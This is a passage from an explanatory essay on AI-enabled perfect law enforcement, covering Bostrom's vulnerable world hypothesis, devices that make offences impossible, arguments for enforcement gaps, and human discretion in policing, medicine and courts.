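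Suppose two districts each have 1,000 cannabis users, and the police arrest 100 of them (10 per cent) in the poor district and 20 (2 per cent) in the rich one. With full detection, they would arrest 1,000 in each. This would remove the disparity by treating the rich district worse, but the poor district would also have ten times as many arrests as before, and the people whom the old system singled out would gain nothing directly.

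They might gain through politics, because wealthy parents whose children were all facing charges would probably demand a change in the law, and legislators listen to such parents. Ulysses Grant made this argument in his 1869 inaugural address as US president, saying he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. Selective enforcement protects bad laws because it spares the people with the influence to change them. The next section discusses the reply that people often discover a law is bad by breaking it.

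The argument also holds only if every detected offence is treated the same way. If software records every offence but a prosecutor still decides which ones to charge, the prosecutor has evidence against nearly everybody and can be more selective than any constable. Partial coverage can also make enforcement less even, since street cameras will catch a man selling drugs on a corner and miss one selling them in an office. And a legislature can still aim a law at a particular group, such as a ban on sleeping in parks, which only people without homes are likely to break.

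### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Becker's model assumes that some penalty will deter the offender. A few people are willing to die in order to kill others, and no sentence deters them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology gave such people the means to destroy a city or more.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

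Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Somebody with a grudge would soon have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same.

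According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

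- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people in the last group the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Because no threat would deter them, the state would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom argues that this preventive policing would have to cover everyone if anyone could make the weapon. It would do much less about other dangers he describes, such as a nuclear first strike or severe climate change, where the main problem is getting governments to agree.

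To show what very intensive policing might look like, he describes a "freedom tag", a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. Everyone wears it around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI software, which classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or police unit. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse.

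Bostrom calculates that the tag could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output if its price fell to around $140 per person a year. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world output adjusted for local prices and slightly over 1 per cent without that adjustment. Bostrom adds that at this price the system would probably save money overall, even if no catastrophe threatened, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

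### What Bostrom concludes

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends all this. He concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto reason", meaning one that can be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He considers the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the surveillance would be desirable overall, and he says almost nothing about its dangers because he considers them well known.

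Critics have some grounds for reading Bostrom more strongly. He writes in the paper's policy summary that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. He also writes that if one malicious act could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse such controls on privacy grounds. Both statements are conditional, as his defenders say. One defender, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom's measures become more dangerous to liberty only in proportion to the threat they are meant to meet. Still, anyone who already believes the condition holds will find the paper very close to a recommendation.

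This reason for the tag also justifies only some of its possible uses. Bostrom says it supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it does not support fining a man for drinking beer in a park or letting the same system choose his medical treatment. But the savings that would pay for the tag come from ordinary law enforcement, so a government that built it to stop mass murder would have a financial reason to use it against shoplifting as well.

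A country that used the tags alone would also gain only part of the protection. The tags might stop a resident from blowing up one of its cities, but they could not keep out a disease released abroad, which is why Bostrom pairs policing with global governance.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that enough people want to cause a catastrophe. Those who do would also need the knowledge and the materials, and most terrorists have political aims that the end of civilisation would defeat. Bostrom replies that both Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. His hypothesis is also about future inventions, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a time when every household might have the materials.

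Ćirković suggests reducing the number of would-be destroyers. He fears that heavy surveillance would increase it, and names the danger after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism in support but has no measurements of the effect.

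Bostrom had already argued that halving the number of such people would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the danger. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. The number might be anywhere from one to a million, a range of six tenfold steps. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere along those steps, halving the attackers moves their total by about 0.3 of a step, or 5 per cent of the range. The calculation counts against Ćirković's remedy, but also against his worry, since doubling the attackers would add only about 5 per cent to the danger. He can still answer that even a small reduction would gain time.

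False alarms would be a problem even if the system's operators were honest. Suppose a country of 70 million has 70 plotters, and its software identifies all of them but wrongly accuses one in every 10,000 other people. It would accuse about 7,000 innocent people, or 100 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept jailing innocent people in that proportion after the loss of a few great cities. He may be right about the public, but the 7,000 would suffer a very large loss of liberty.

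The more serious danger is that someone seizes control of the system (see the section on concentrated power). Bostrom himself calls a system kept ready but unused "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before it operates, and letting each official see only what the task requires. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Waiting for clear evidence of danger might not work, because the system would take years to build and there might be only a few hours' warning.

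A permanent tyranny would also be a catastrophe, so the risk of creating one has to be weighed against the risk of devastation that surveillance reduces. Suppose that over a century surveillance cuts the chance of devastation from 5 per cent to 1 per cent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the two are equally bad, the combined risk falls from 6 per cent to 5 per cent, and surveillance is slightly safer. If surveillance raises the chance of tyranny to 8 per cent, the combined risk is 9 per cent and the case for it fails. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Bostrom says that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but he doesn't say how much.

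In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls universal surveillance an extreme solution and suspects that there are better ones. But he wonders whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, though he does not offer a design. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to have done individuals relatively little harm. He also notes that Apple, unlike the Stasi, has no power of life and death over him. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because it means that obvious improvements remain untried.

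Narrower controls might make the tag unnecessary. Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can anticipate dangerous inventions and avoid them. Critics add that better vaccines and protective equipment could limit the harm from an engineered disease without anyone watching the public. Bostrom answers that partial measures protect against only some inventions, and perhaps only for a time. This is true partly by definition, since a technology that a cheap vaccine could defeat would not count as a black ball.

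He nevertheless recommends starting with such measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and suppliers could check who their customers are. Governments could limit DNA-making machines to a few closely monitored firms instead of letting anybody buy one. Health services could watch for outbreaks, which is the only role his argument gives them. These controls would mainly affect people who work with dangerous materials and would not require anyone to wear a camera.

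## The case for leaving people room to break rules

Full enforcement of ordinary laws would affect nearly everyone, because nearly everyone breaks some of them. The Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020, in a country of about 17 million people, as Custers notes in *The right to break the law?* (2023). He is one of several legal scholars who argue, without defending the offences or the offenders, that a free society needs a gap between what the law forbids and what the state enforces. In their view, a state able to stop every breach would lose much of the evidence that its laws are wrong, and its citizens would lose practice in judging for themselves.

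### Punishing an offence and making it impossible

Perfect enforcement can work by punishment or by prevention, but only punishment leaves people able to break the rule. If a camera catches every driver who runs a red light, drivers can still run it and pay the fine, but they cannot if the car brakes by itself. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Rich calls a legal requirement to fit such brakes an "impossibility structure". By his definition, the government must require the measure, the aim must be to make the offence practically impossible rather than just to deter it, and the measure must apply to everybody. A court order for a convicted drunk driver to fit a breath-test lock does not qualify, because it applies only to a driver the court has found dangerous. A law that puts the lock in every new car also restricts people whom no court has found dangerous, so the state needs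 some other justification.

Americans rejected a device that forced them to wear seat belts but later accepted laws that they could break. In the 1970s, regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers complained of Big Brother, and Congress forbade the requirement. In 1984, states began making it an offence to travel without a belt, and nearly all now do. The comparison is imperfect because the early interlocks could also stop a car from starting when a heavy bag of groceries was on the front seat.

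### A car that will not start for a drunk driver

Rich uses drunk driving as his example. When he wrote, the American government and carmakers were developing a sensor that would measure a driver's alcohol level without the driver blowing into a tube, and keep the car from moving if the level was too high. In 2021 Congress told the road safety regulator to require technology against drunk driving in new cars, but the regulator missed its November 2024 deadline for writing the rule.

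The main benefit on Rich's list is preventing deaths and injuries. The state also saves money on investigations, trials and prison, which he put at a little under $24,000 per prisoner a year. The would-be offender keeps a job and a clean record, and the family keeps a parent at home. Police no longer choose whom to stop, so they cannot choose by race, and they have less reason to pull over sober drivers. A lock also avoids two common complaints about speed cameras, since it treats nobody as a criminal and raises no money for the government.

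Rich, however, counts any loss of choice as a drawback, even though American courts recognise no right to commit a crime. A larger drawback is that devices that prevent crime also stop some lawful acts. In a hypothetical city, people make a million car trips a day, and the driver is drunk on 5,000 of them. A sensor that stops 99 per cent of drunk drivers, and wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000, would prevent 4,950 drunk trips and block 995 lawful ones. Sober drivers can contest a wrongful charge in court, but a hearing cannot restore a trip they missed because the car would not start.

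Some breaches of the law do more good than harm. A woman who has been drinking may need to drive away from a man who is attacking her. If she did, a prosecutor could drop the case, or a court could accept that she had no safer choice, but an ignition lock that detects alcohol would stop her from driving at all. An emergency override would let her drive away, but other drunk drivers would use it too.

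Rich adds several less obvious drawbacks. The sensor would collect information about people who came close to offending, and a manufacturer could easily add a location tracker that insurers and the police would like to use. The few drivers who defeated the lock would be the most determined, and by then the police might have moved their patrols elsewhere. Finally, the public learns from trials why an act is wrong, and there are no trials for a crime that nobody commits.

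By these criteria, drunk driving is a good candidate for prevention. The harm is large and well established, people have few good reasons to drive drunk, and a passive sensor requires almost nothing of a sober driver. The same criteria count heavily against using medicine to prevent crime, which a combined police and health system would be well placed to do. Some courts already order drugs that suppress sex offenders' sexual urges. Rich considers it far-fetched but theoretically possible that a government might put a drug in the water supply to remove everyone's criminal urges. Such a drug would invade people's bodies and change what they want as well as what they can do.

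### Inefficiency as a safeguard

Legislators have always written laws knowing that the police will miss most minor breaches and overlook others. In Becker's terms, a £100 fine that a speeding driver pays one time in 50 is an expected penalty of £2. If cameras catch the driver every time, the expected penalty rises to £100 without legislators having voted for the increase.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) propose a principle of conservation, under which a government that makes one stage of enforcement more efficient should generally preserve or add inefficiency in another. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis (which includes deciding who is guilty) and action, meaning punishment. A red-light system can automate all three by photographing a car, looking up the owner and posting a fine. Under the principle, a government might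 put cameras at every junction but require a person to examine each case before a fine goes out. The number of fines would then depend on how many reviewers the government was willing to pay.

Slowness is a crude safeguard, because an innocent driver also has to wait for someone to look at the photograph. If the only problem is that penalties have become too severe, legislators could cut the fine to £2. Speeding would then cost the driver the same on average as before, and he would still be free to do it. But the authorities would have a record of every time he sped, whereas before they caught him only one time in 50.

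Many people want a real chance of escaping detection. In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic cameras, and Custers reports the argument that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. The state's lower house preferred to regulate the cameras.

The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher looks for a firmer basis in constitutional law. Courts usually object to surveillance because it deters people from lawful acts or affects too many innocent people. He expects both objections to weaken as AI improves, since an accurate system could ignore everyone except offenders. He therefore searches for a limit that would apply even to accurate technology, and proposes a "right to violate the law". This right would not excuse offenders whom the police catch by ordinary means.

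American judges have reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about police who tracked a car by satellite for four weeks, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had never expected the police to follow their every movement for so long, because the police mostly could not. In 2018 a majority of the Supreme Court relied on this reasoning to protect mobile phone location records. The law thus came to protect privacy that people once had because the police could not easily track them. But this protection depends on what people expect, and those who have grown up with constant tracking may expect it to continue.

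Custers rejects a literal right to break the law, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to obey. He would let officers and judges decline to enforce a rule if they explain why. Such leniency (discussed in the next section) would protect non-interference better than non-domination, since a person whose freedom depends on an officer's tolerance can lose it when the officer changes.

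### Laws written for one person

AI might remove some of the need for room to break rules by making the rules fit better. In 2017 the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett described "microdirectives", legal commands that a computer calculates for one person in one situation. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. A good driver on an empty road would get a higher limit and have less reason to break it.

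Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, imagine people receiving automated personal commands all day about how to cross the street or what they may post online, with prosecutors using any disobedience as evidence. They doubt that anyone could defend themselves against such a charge. American defendants already struggle to obtain the software inside the breath-testing machines used to charge them, and a system issuing countless commands would be far harder to examine. Penney and Schneier would allow these commands in harmless areas of administration where no basic freedom is at risk.

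Their objection would be much weaker if the system could explain its decisions clearly. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) raises two objections that would remain. People who suffer under a law that applies to everybody can recognise each other and complain together. Günther expects solidarity between citizens to collapse if each person receives a private command, because nobody would know what the others have to do. He also fears "moral atrophy", in which people who only follow instructions lose the ability to make their own judgements, including about the instructions.

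Günther does not measure this atrophy, and a century of obeying traffic lights has not obviously made drivers worse at moral reasoning. He accepts that the danger depends on how far automation goes, and that it would be hard to argue publicly against a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit or stops a drunk person from driving it. His objection is much stronger against a system that tells people what to do for most of the day.

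### How rule-breaking changes laws

In their July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Penney argue that some laws change only because people break them. Their examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were at first illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to think them morally acceptable while they were still illegal, and then the law changed. For opinion to change first, some people had to break the law and others had to see that no harm followed.

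People who break a rule give society evidence about how risky the forbidden act is. If 3,000 people break it and none of them causes harm, an observer can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. After only 30 harmless breaches, the same confidence is justified only for a risk below about 1 in 10. If nobody can break the rule, legislators have no such evidence with which to test their original assumption. The calculation is valid only if any harm would be detected and the rule-breakers resemble everyone else. People who speed only on empty roads, for example, provide little evidence about what would happen if everybody sped.

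Custers compares the process to evolution, with breaches of the law as mutations and changes in the law as natural selection. Many Western countries, for example, stopped prosecuting blasphemy in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed the laws against it. He admits that most breaches, like most mutations, do no good, and that evolution favours whatever fits its surroundings, which is not necessarily better.

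The American history of same-sex relationships gives Schneier and Penney partial support. In 1960 every state had a law against sodomy. Illinois dropped its law in 1961, when it adopted a criminal code based largely on a model that legal experts had drafted. No mass movement of openly gay people was behind the change, so argument alone could change a law. But most states did not follow for at least a decade, and in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote. According to his biographer, he told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he had never met a homosexual.

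By 2003 many more Americans knew gay people who lived openly, and the Court struck down the remaining laws after Texas police arrested two men in a private flat. Perfect enforcement would have brought such a case to court decades earlier, probably before judges who would have upheld the law. It would also have imprisoned or separated the couples whose ordinary lives were changing people's minds. Illinois shows that Schneier and Penney go too far when they write that progress "becomes impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. More likely, reform would have come later and reached fewer places.

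Racial segregation, which Custers also discusses, ended differently. The black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 wanted the police and the newspapers to see them, so total detection would not have stopped their protest and might have helped it. A door that would not open for black customers would have prevented it. Open protest requires that people be able to break a rule, while couples living quietly together also needed the police not to find them.

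In 1990, New York police arrested AIDS activists for handing out clean needles, when having a syringe without a prescription was a crime in the state. A judge acquitted them in 1991 because they had acted to prevent a greater harm, and the state authorised needle exchanges the following year. A system that linked pharmacy stocks to police records might have cut off the needles before anyone could show that they saved lives.

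Governments can also learn from places with different laws. After voters in Colorado legalised recreational marijuana in 2012, other states could study the results without anyone breaking a state law. Legal change is often a better experiment than secret disobedience, because researchers can count what happens. But some government has to go first, and a national system that applied one rule everywhere would leave fewer places to compare.

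### Spontaneity as a value

According to the argument from social progress, rule-breaking is valuable because others learn from it. John Stuart Mill gave a further reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted people to try different "experiments of living", partly because nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good. He also thought that choosing develops a person's judgement, as exercise develops a muscle, so someone who merely follows custom misses that development even if the custom is excellent.

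Mill held that society should interfere with an adult only to prevent harm to others. This directly supports repealing laws against harmless experiments in living, not breaking them. But a gap in enforcement is useful to someone who agrees with Mill and lives under legislators who do not.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt described spontaneity as the human power to begin something new, which nobody can explain as only a reaction to circumstances. She argued that total rule has to destroy this power because it makes people unpredictable. In her account of the Nazi and Soviet camps, the authorities first took away prisoners' legal rights, then made it impossible for them to act on conscience, and finally tried to reduce them to bundles of predictable reactions.

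Arendt's account of terror is relevant here because an optimising system also works better when people are predictable. This does not mean that traffic cameras are a step towards concentration camps, and a mild and efficient system would not need terror. Günther draws on another of her arguments, that thinkers since Plato have been tempted to treat politics as a craft in which the ruler makes a plan and the citizens carry it out. In such a society, a person who decides at midnight to swim in a closed reservoir disrupts the plan, even if she harms nobody.

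Most spontaneous acts, such as changing jobs, falling in love or writing a novel, are legal while laws are fairly few. But cheap enforcement may encourage legislators to write more laws, because a rule that would once have needed thousands of inspectors becomes almost free to enforce. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a law-review essay in the form of a speech from the year 2031, describes a machine called the Watcher that reports almost every crime. In the essay's deliberately absurd examples, once detection costs nearly nothing, legislators propose to ban lateness for meetings and to make it a crime not to brush one's teeth twice a day.

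### Would total detection improve the law?

Many people think bad laws should be repealed, and President Grant argued that strict enforcement speeds up repeal. Steven Foster, a lawyer, makes a similar argument in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*. He says that if speed cameras caught every driver who went one mile per hour over the limit, angry voters would make their representatives raise it. He still rejects perfect enforcement because he thinks it would weaken virtue and invite tyranny.

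Voters can also get rid of the cameras. Rich notes that some American jurisdictions have outlawed speed traps and red-light cameras. They kept the traffic rules but made it easier for drivers to break them without being caught. This suggests that some voters want a strict law for other people and some leeway for themselves.

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* gives reasons to doubt that drug laws would be repealed even if the Watcher stayed on. At first the Watcher reports far more drug users than the prisons could hold, and many people call for milder laws. But it also publishes offenders' names, which leaves them too disgraced to campaign effectively, and the rich ones ask for mercy for themselves instead of a change in the law. Employers and parents find that they like knowing who takes drugs. Then fear of detection reduces drug use, the state can punish more of the remaining users, and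 the movement for reform fades.

The story is fiction and proves nothing about real politics, but it illustrates a condition that Grant's argument depends on. Full enforcement is most likely to change a law when most voters break it, and least likely when the offenders are few and despised. Drivers who speed can safely complain because they are numerous and not very ashamed. Gay men in 1960 were a minority, and a man who complained publicly could lose his job. Custers adds that unjust governments often have unjust procedures for changing the law. Under apartheid, most black South Africans could not vote for the parliament that made the rules.

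A more troubling reply is that enforcement gaps favour the powerful, as the figures on cannabis arrests suggest. For much of the period when black Americans were jailed for sitting in seats reserved for white people, white mobs murdered black people and the authorities rarely prosecuted anyone. People with a private house and a good lawyer have always found it easier to enjoy the freedom to experiment that Schneier and Penney admire.

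A deliberate gap in enforcement could be fairer than an accidental one. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* mentions a proposal to let the Watcher report only one crime in three, chosen without regard to who committed it. The fictional speaker dismisses the idea by asking his audience to imagine "explaining that lottery to victims". This objection works for burglary but not for marijuana use, which has no victim. A random gap would give a poor user the same chance of escaping punishment as a rich one, as long as prosecutors then treated them alike.

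### Which offences the argument covers

The case for leaving people room to break rules is strongest for acts that affect only consenting adults, such as a private sexual relationship, and for peaceful protest against a law that people cannot easily change by voting. It also covers minor rules that forbid harmless acts along with harmful ones. For example, a by-law against drinking in parks presumably exists to prevent drunken disorder, but it also applies to a man who drinks a beer there without causing any.

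The argument for leaving people room to break rules does not cover murder, rape, assault, robbery, fraud or making a weapon that could destroy a city. Murder, for example, is already known to be harmful, and it takes away all the victim's freedom, which that room was supposed to protect. Drunk driving is also excluded because its harm is well known, although the objections to a faulty lock or a hidden tracker still apply. The argument also excludes officials who break the rules that restrain them, because their offences reduce other people's freedom.

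Speeding falls in between, because some drivers can safely exceed a limit but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk. A small fine for every offence seems better than a car that cannot speed or a camera that rarely works.

The hardest problem is that privacy protects harmful acts as well as harmless ones. It protected gay couples, but also men who beat their wives. A machine that reported only violence would separate the two, but it would have to watch every home, and somebody would have to decide what it reported. Custers thinks that society should choose which laws require unconditional compliance. In the story of the Watcher, the machine is at first allowed to report only violent felonies, terrorism and threats to national security. After a financial scandal a week later, all felonies with sentences of ten years or more are added. People accused of minor offences then ask the machine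 to clear them, and eventually it reports almost everything. The fictional Supreme Court then limits it to laws that serve a substantial public interest, which surprises even the man who helped to build it.

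## The case for human judgement in the single case

Even if every offence were detected, a man who drinks a beer in the park could keep doing so if a constable chose to leave him alone. Defenders of discretion argue that no rule written in advance fits every case. Some add that the state owes anyone facing punishment a human decision, even if a machine would decide better.

### Who holds discretion in policing

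The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make public policy as well as carrying it out. Legislators write the law, but residents experience it through the decisions of individual officials. If every constable in a town ignores people who cycle on the pavement, the town permits it in practice. Lipsky thought officials could not avoid such choices, because their goals conflict and the situations they meet are too varied for any manual to cover. A constable, for example, must keep order and also respect people's rights.

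In his unflattering portrait, these officials have more cases than they have time for, so they sort people into types and make more effort for those who seem deserving. A constable with ten calls waiting is unlikely to have time to consider each person's circumstances, even though she has the discretion to fit the law to the case.

In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described how computers had moved this authority in the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided each case themselves. Later, software guided their decisions, and eventually it decided nearly all cases alone. Discretion passed to the software's designers, because they had to turn the words of the law into exact conditions. If a law gives a larger grant to students who live away from home, for example, a designer must decide whether that includes a student who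 spends three nights a week with her parents, and the answer will apply to every such student in the country.

Police software would need the same kind of translation. A law may let officers search anyone they reasonably suspect of carrying a weapon, but an optimising system needs a number, such as a 10 per cent chance that the person has one. At that threshold, police would search up to nine innocent people for each weapon found. A constable who searches too many people affects one neighbourhood and has to face its residents, while a designer who sets the threshold too low affects every neighbourhood without having to face anyone who lives there. Advocates of automation can answer that a parliament can debate a written threshold but not the private thresholds of thousands of constables. This is a real advantage if the government publishes the number.

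### Two patients with the same file

Doctors also need discretion because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient wants from it. Suppose two 60-year-old women have the same cancer, test results and medical history. One is a retired accountant and the other makes violins. Treatment A saves slightly more lives than treatment B, but leaves half the survivors with permanently numb fingers.

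A doctor asks each woman what risk of immediate death she would accept to keep the feeling in her fingers. The accountant says 2 per cent and the violin maker says 20 per cent. Each answer shows how much worse than full health the woman considers life with numb fingers, so it can serve as a weight in a score. All the figures are invented.

| Per 100 patients, after five years | Treatment A | Treatment B |
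|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 80 | 77 |
| Survivors with numb fingers | 40 | 0 |
| Score for the accountant | 80 − 0.02 × 40 = 79.2 | 77 |
| Score for the violin maker | 80 − 0.20 × 40 = 72 | 77 |

The accountant should have A and the violin maker should have B, but a system that optimised for survival would give both women A. Adding a penalty for numbness would not solve the problem. Treatment A produces 3 more survivors and 40 more cases of numbness, so it is better for anyone who gives numbness less than 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, of the weight they give death, and worse for anyone who gives it more. With any single penalty, the system would give both women the same treatment, which would be wrong for one of them. More medical data would not help, because the women do not differ medically. If their doctors gave them different treatments, an audit for noise that compared only the two files would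 count the difference as a fault.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses this danger using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. She argues that if the value judgements in such a system are "fixed and covert", medicine could slide back into paternalism, with a computer rather than a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. The secrecy matters as much as the fixed weights. If a doctor recommends A because it offers the best chance of living, the violin maker can reply that she wants something else. But a ranked list with A at the top looks like a medical finding, so she may not realise that there is anything to dispute.

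IBM sold the main assets of its Watson Health division in 2022, but the problem does not depend on that product. McDougall wants medical AI to be "value-flexible", so that it responds to each patient's goals, and she thinks such systems could help doctors and patients discuss values openly. In the example, the system would ask each woman how she weighs her goals before ranking the treatments. A current chatbot could hold that conversation for as long as the patient liked, which few doctors can do.

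Doctors are often poor at guessing what patients want. In 2012 Albert Mulley and colleagues reported that doctors expected 71 per cent of breast cancer patients to rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent did. A system that asked these patients about their priorities would respect them better than a doctor who relied on assumptions.

But patients' answers depend on how the question is worded. Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues found in 1982 that people choosing between treatments for lung cancer were less willing to have surgery when they read the chance of dying than when they read the equivalent chance of surviving. The wording affected doctors as well as patients. Whoever worded the questions for a national system could therefore steer patients towards the cheaper treatment while appearing to follow their wishes. Individual doctors can also steer patients,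 but they don't all steer them the same way. Many patients also have no settled preference to report, and discover what they want only by talking it over.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that she confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could make medicine more personal, and fails to separate advice from decisions. Large datasets might show that people who work with their hands tend to fear numbness, but the system would then be guessing the violin maker's preference from her group when it could ask her. The distinction between advice and decisions is a better defence of Watson, since a doctor could ignore its recommendations. It would not defend a centralised system whose recommendation determined which treatment the state would pay for.

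### Looking at the person

The violin maker complains that the system treated her as a typical patient, and defendants make a similar complaint about risk scores. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, discusses individual justice, in which a decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

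For example, a man at a bail hearing may have missed three court dates. Of every 100 people with his record, 40 miss the next date too, so a program estimates his risk at 40 per cent. He tells the judge that he missed all three while nursing his mother, who has since died. The judge can question him, believe him and send him home, even though the program's designers did not think to include a parent's illness or death.

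The judge is also generalising, since she assumes that people usually come to court once whatever kept them away has gone. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that nearly every decision about an individual rests on such generalisations. But she can recognise a reason that nobody listed in advance, which a program limited to fixed fields can't do. Language models have narrowed this difference, because they can read the man's statement and treat his mother's death as relevant. The model is arguably still only comparing him with more people, but it is hard to show that the judge does anything else.

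Looking at the person does not guarantee accuracy either. The man may be lying, and the judges in the New York bail study saw defendants in person but still released many whom the program correctly ranked as high risks. If individual justice is worth having, part of its value must lie in letting the man explain himself to somebody who can change the result.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human failings do not show that machines make better decisions about people. Such decisions involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and perhaps never will be. Automated decisions also rely heavily on what can be counted, and leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. A judge deciding whether to jail a mother may think about who will look after her children. A program that estimates only whether she will return to court leaves the children out,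 so its estimate can be correct while the decision to jail her is still wrong. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that legal judgments have traditionally drawn their credibility from a careful evaluation of one individual, whereas predictive algorithms draw theirs from patterns in a population.

An American court has enforced something close to individual justice. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. The court ruled in her favour because the contractor had no "ascertainable standards", did not reveal which factors the algorithm used and gave no "individualized rationale" for the result. Software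 with published standards and an explanation of her result might meet these demands for rules and reasons, so the ruling gives less support to Binns's claim that the judgement must be human.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judgement that better technology cannot weaken, because they expect the usual argument, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin". They argue instead that equality between citizens in a democracy requires decision-makers to be subject to the same kind of decision they make. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day stand trial for theft before similar jurors. Software can't go to prison, so it can never face the judgement it gives.

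Because the argument does not depend on accuracy, following it can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose juries would wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants and software would wrongly convict 5. Keeping juries would send 15 more innocent people to prison, and they might reasonably ask what they had gained from being convicted by their equals. Judges are also less exposed to the laws they apply than the theory implies. A prosperous judge who fines a man for sleeping in a park is subject to the same by-law but is very unlikely to break it. Jurors, who come from the general population, fit the theory better.

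Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts role reversal as an ideal for human judges but thinks it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One of those ends is presumably to stop people from imposing burdens they will never bear themselves. Unlike an AI judge, the ministers who choose its objective have comforts to protect, so it may matter more that they live under the system without exemptions than that the judge could be a defendant.

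Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, later put more weight on mercy. They argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A programmer could tell a system to shorten one sentence in ten, or the sentence of every defendant over 80. The first instruction would create a lottery and the second a rule, but neither would involve anyone deciding to spare a particular person who deserves punishment. This seems right about what "mercy" means, although a defendant who was released early might not care about the distinction.

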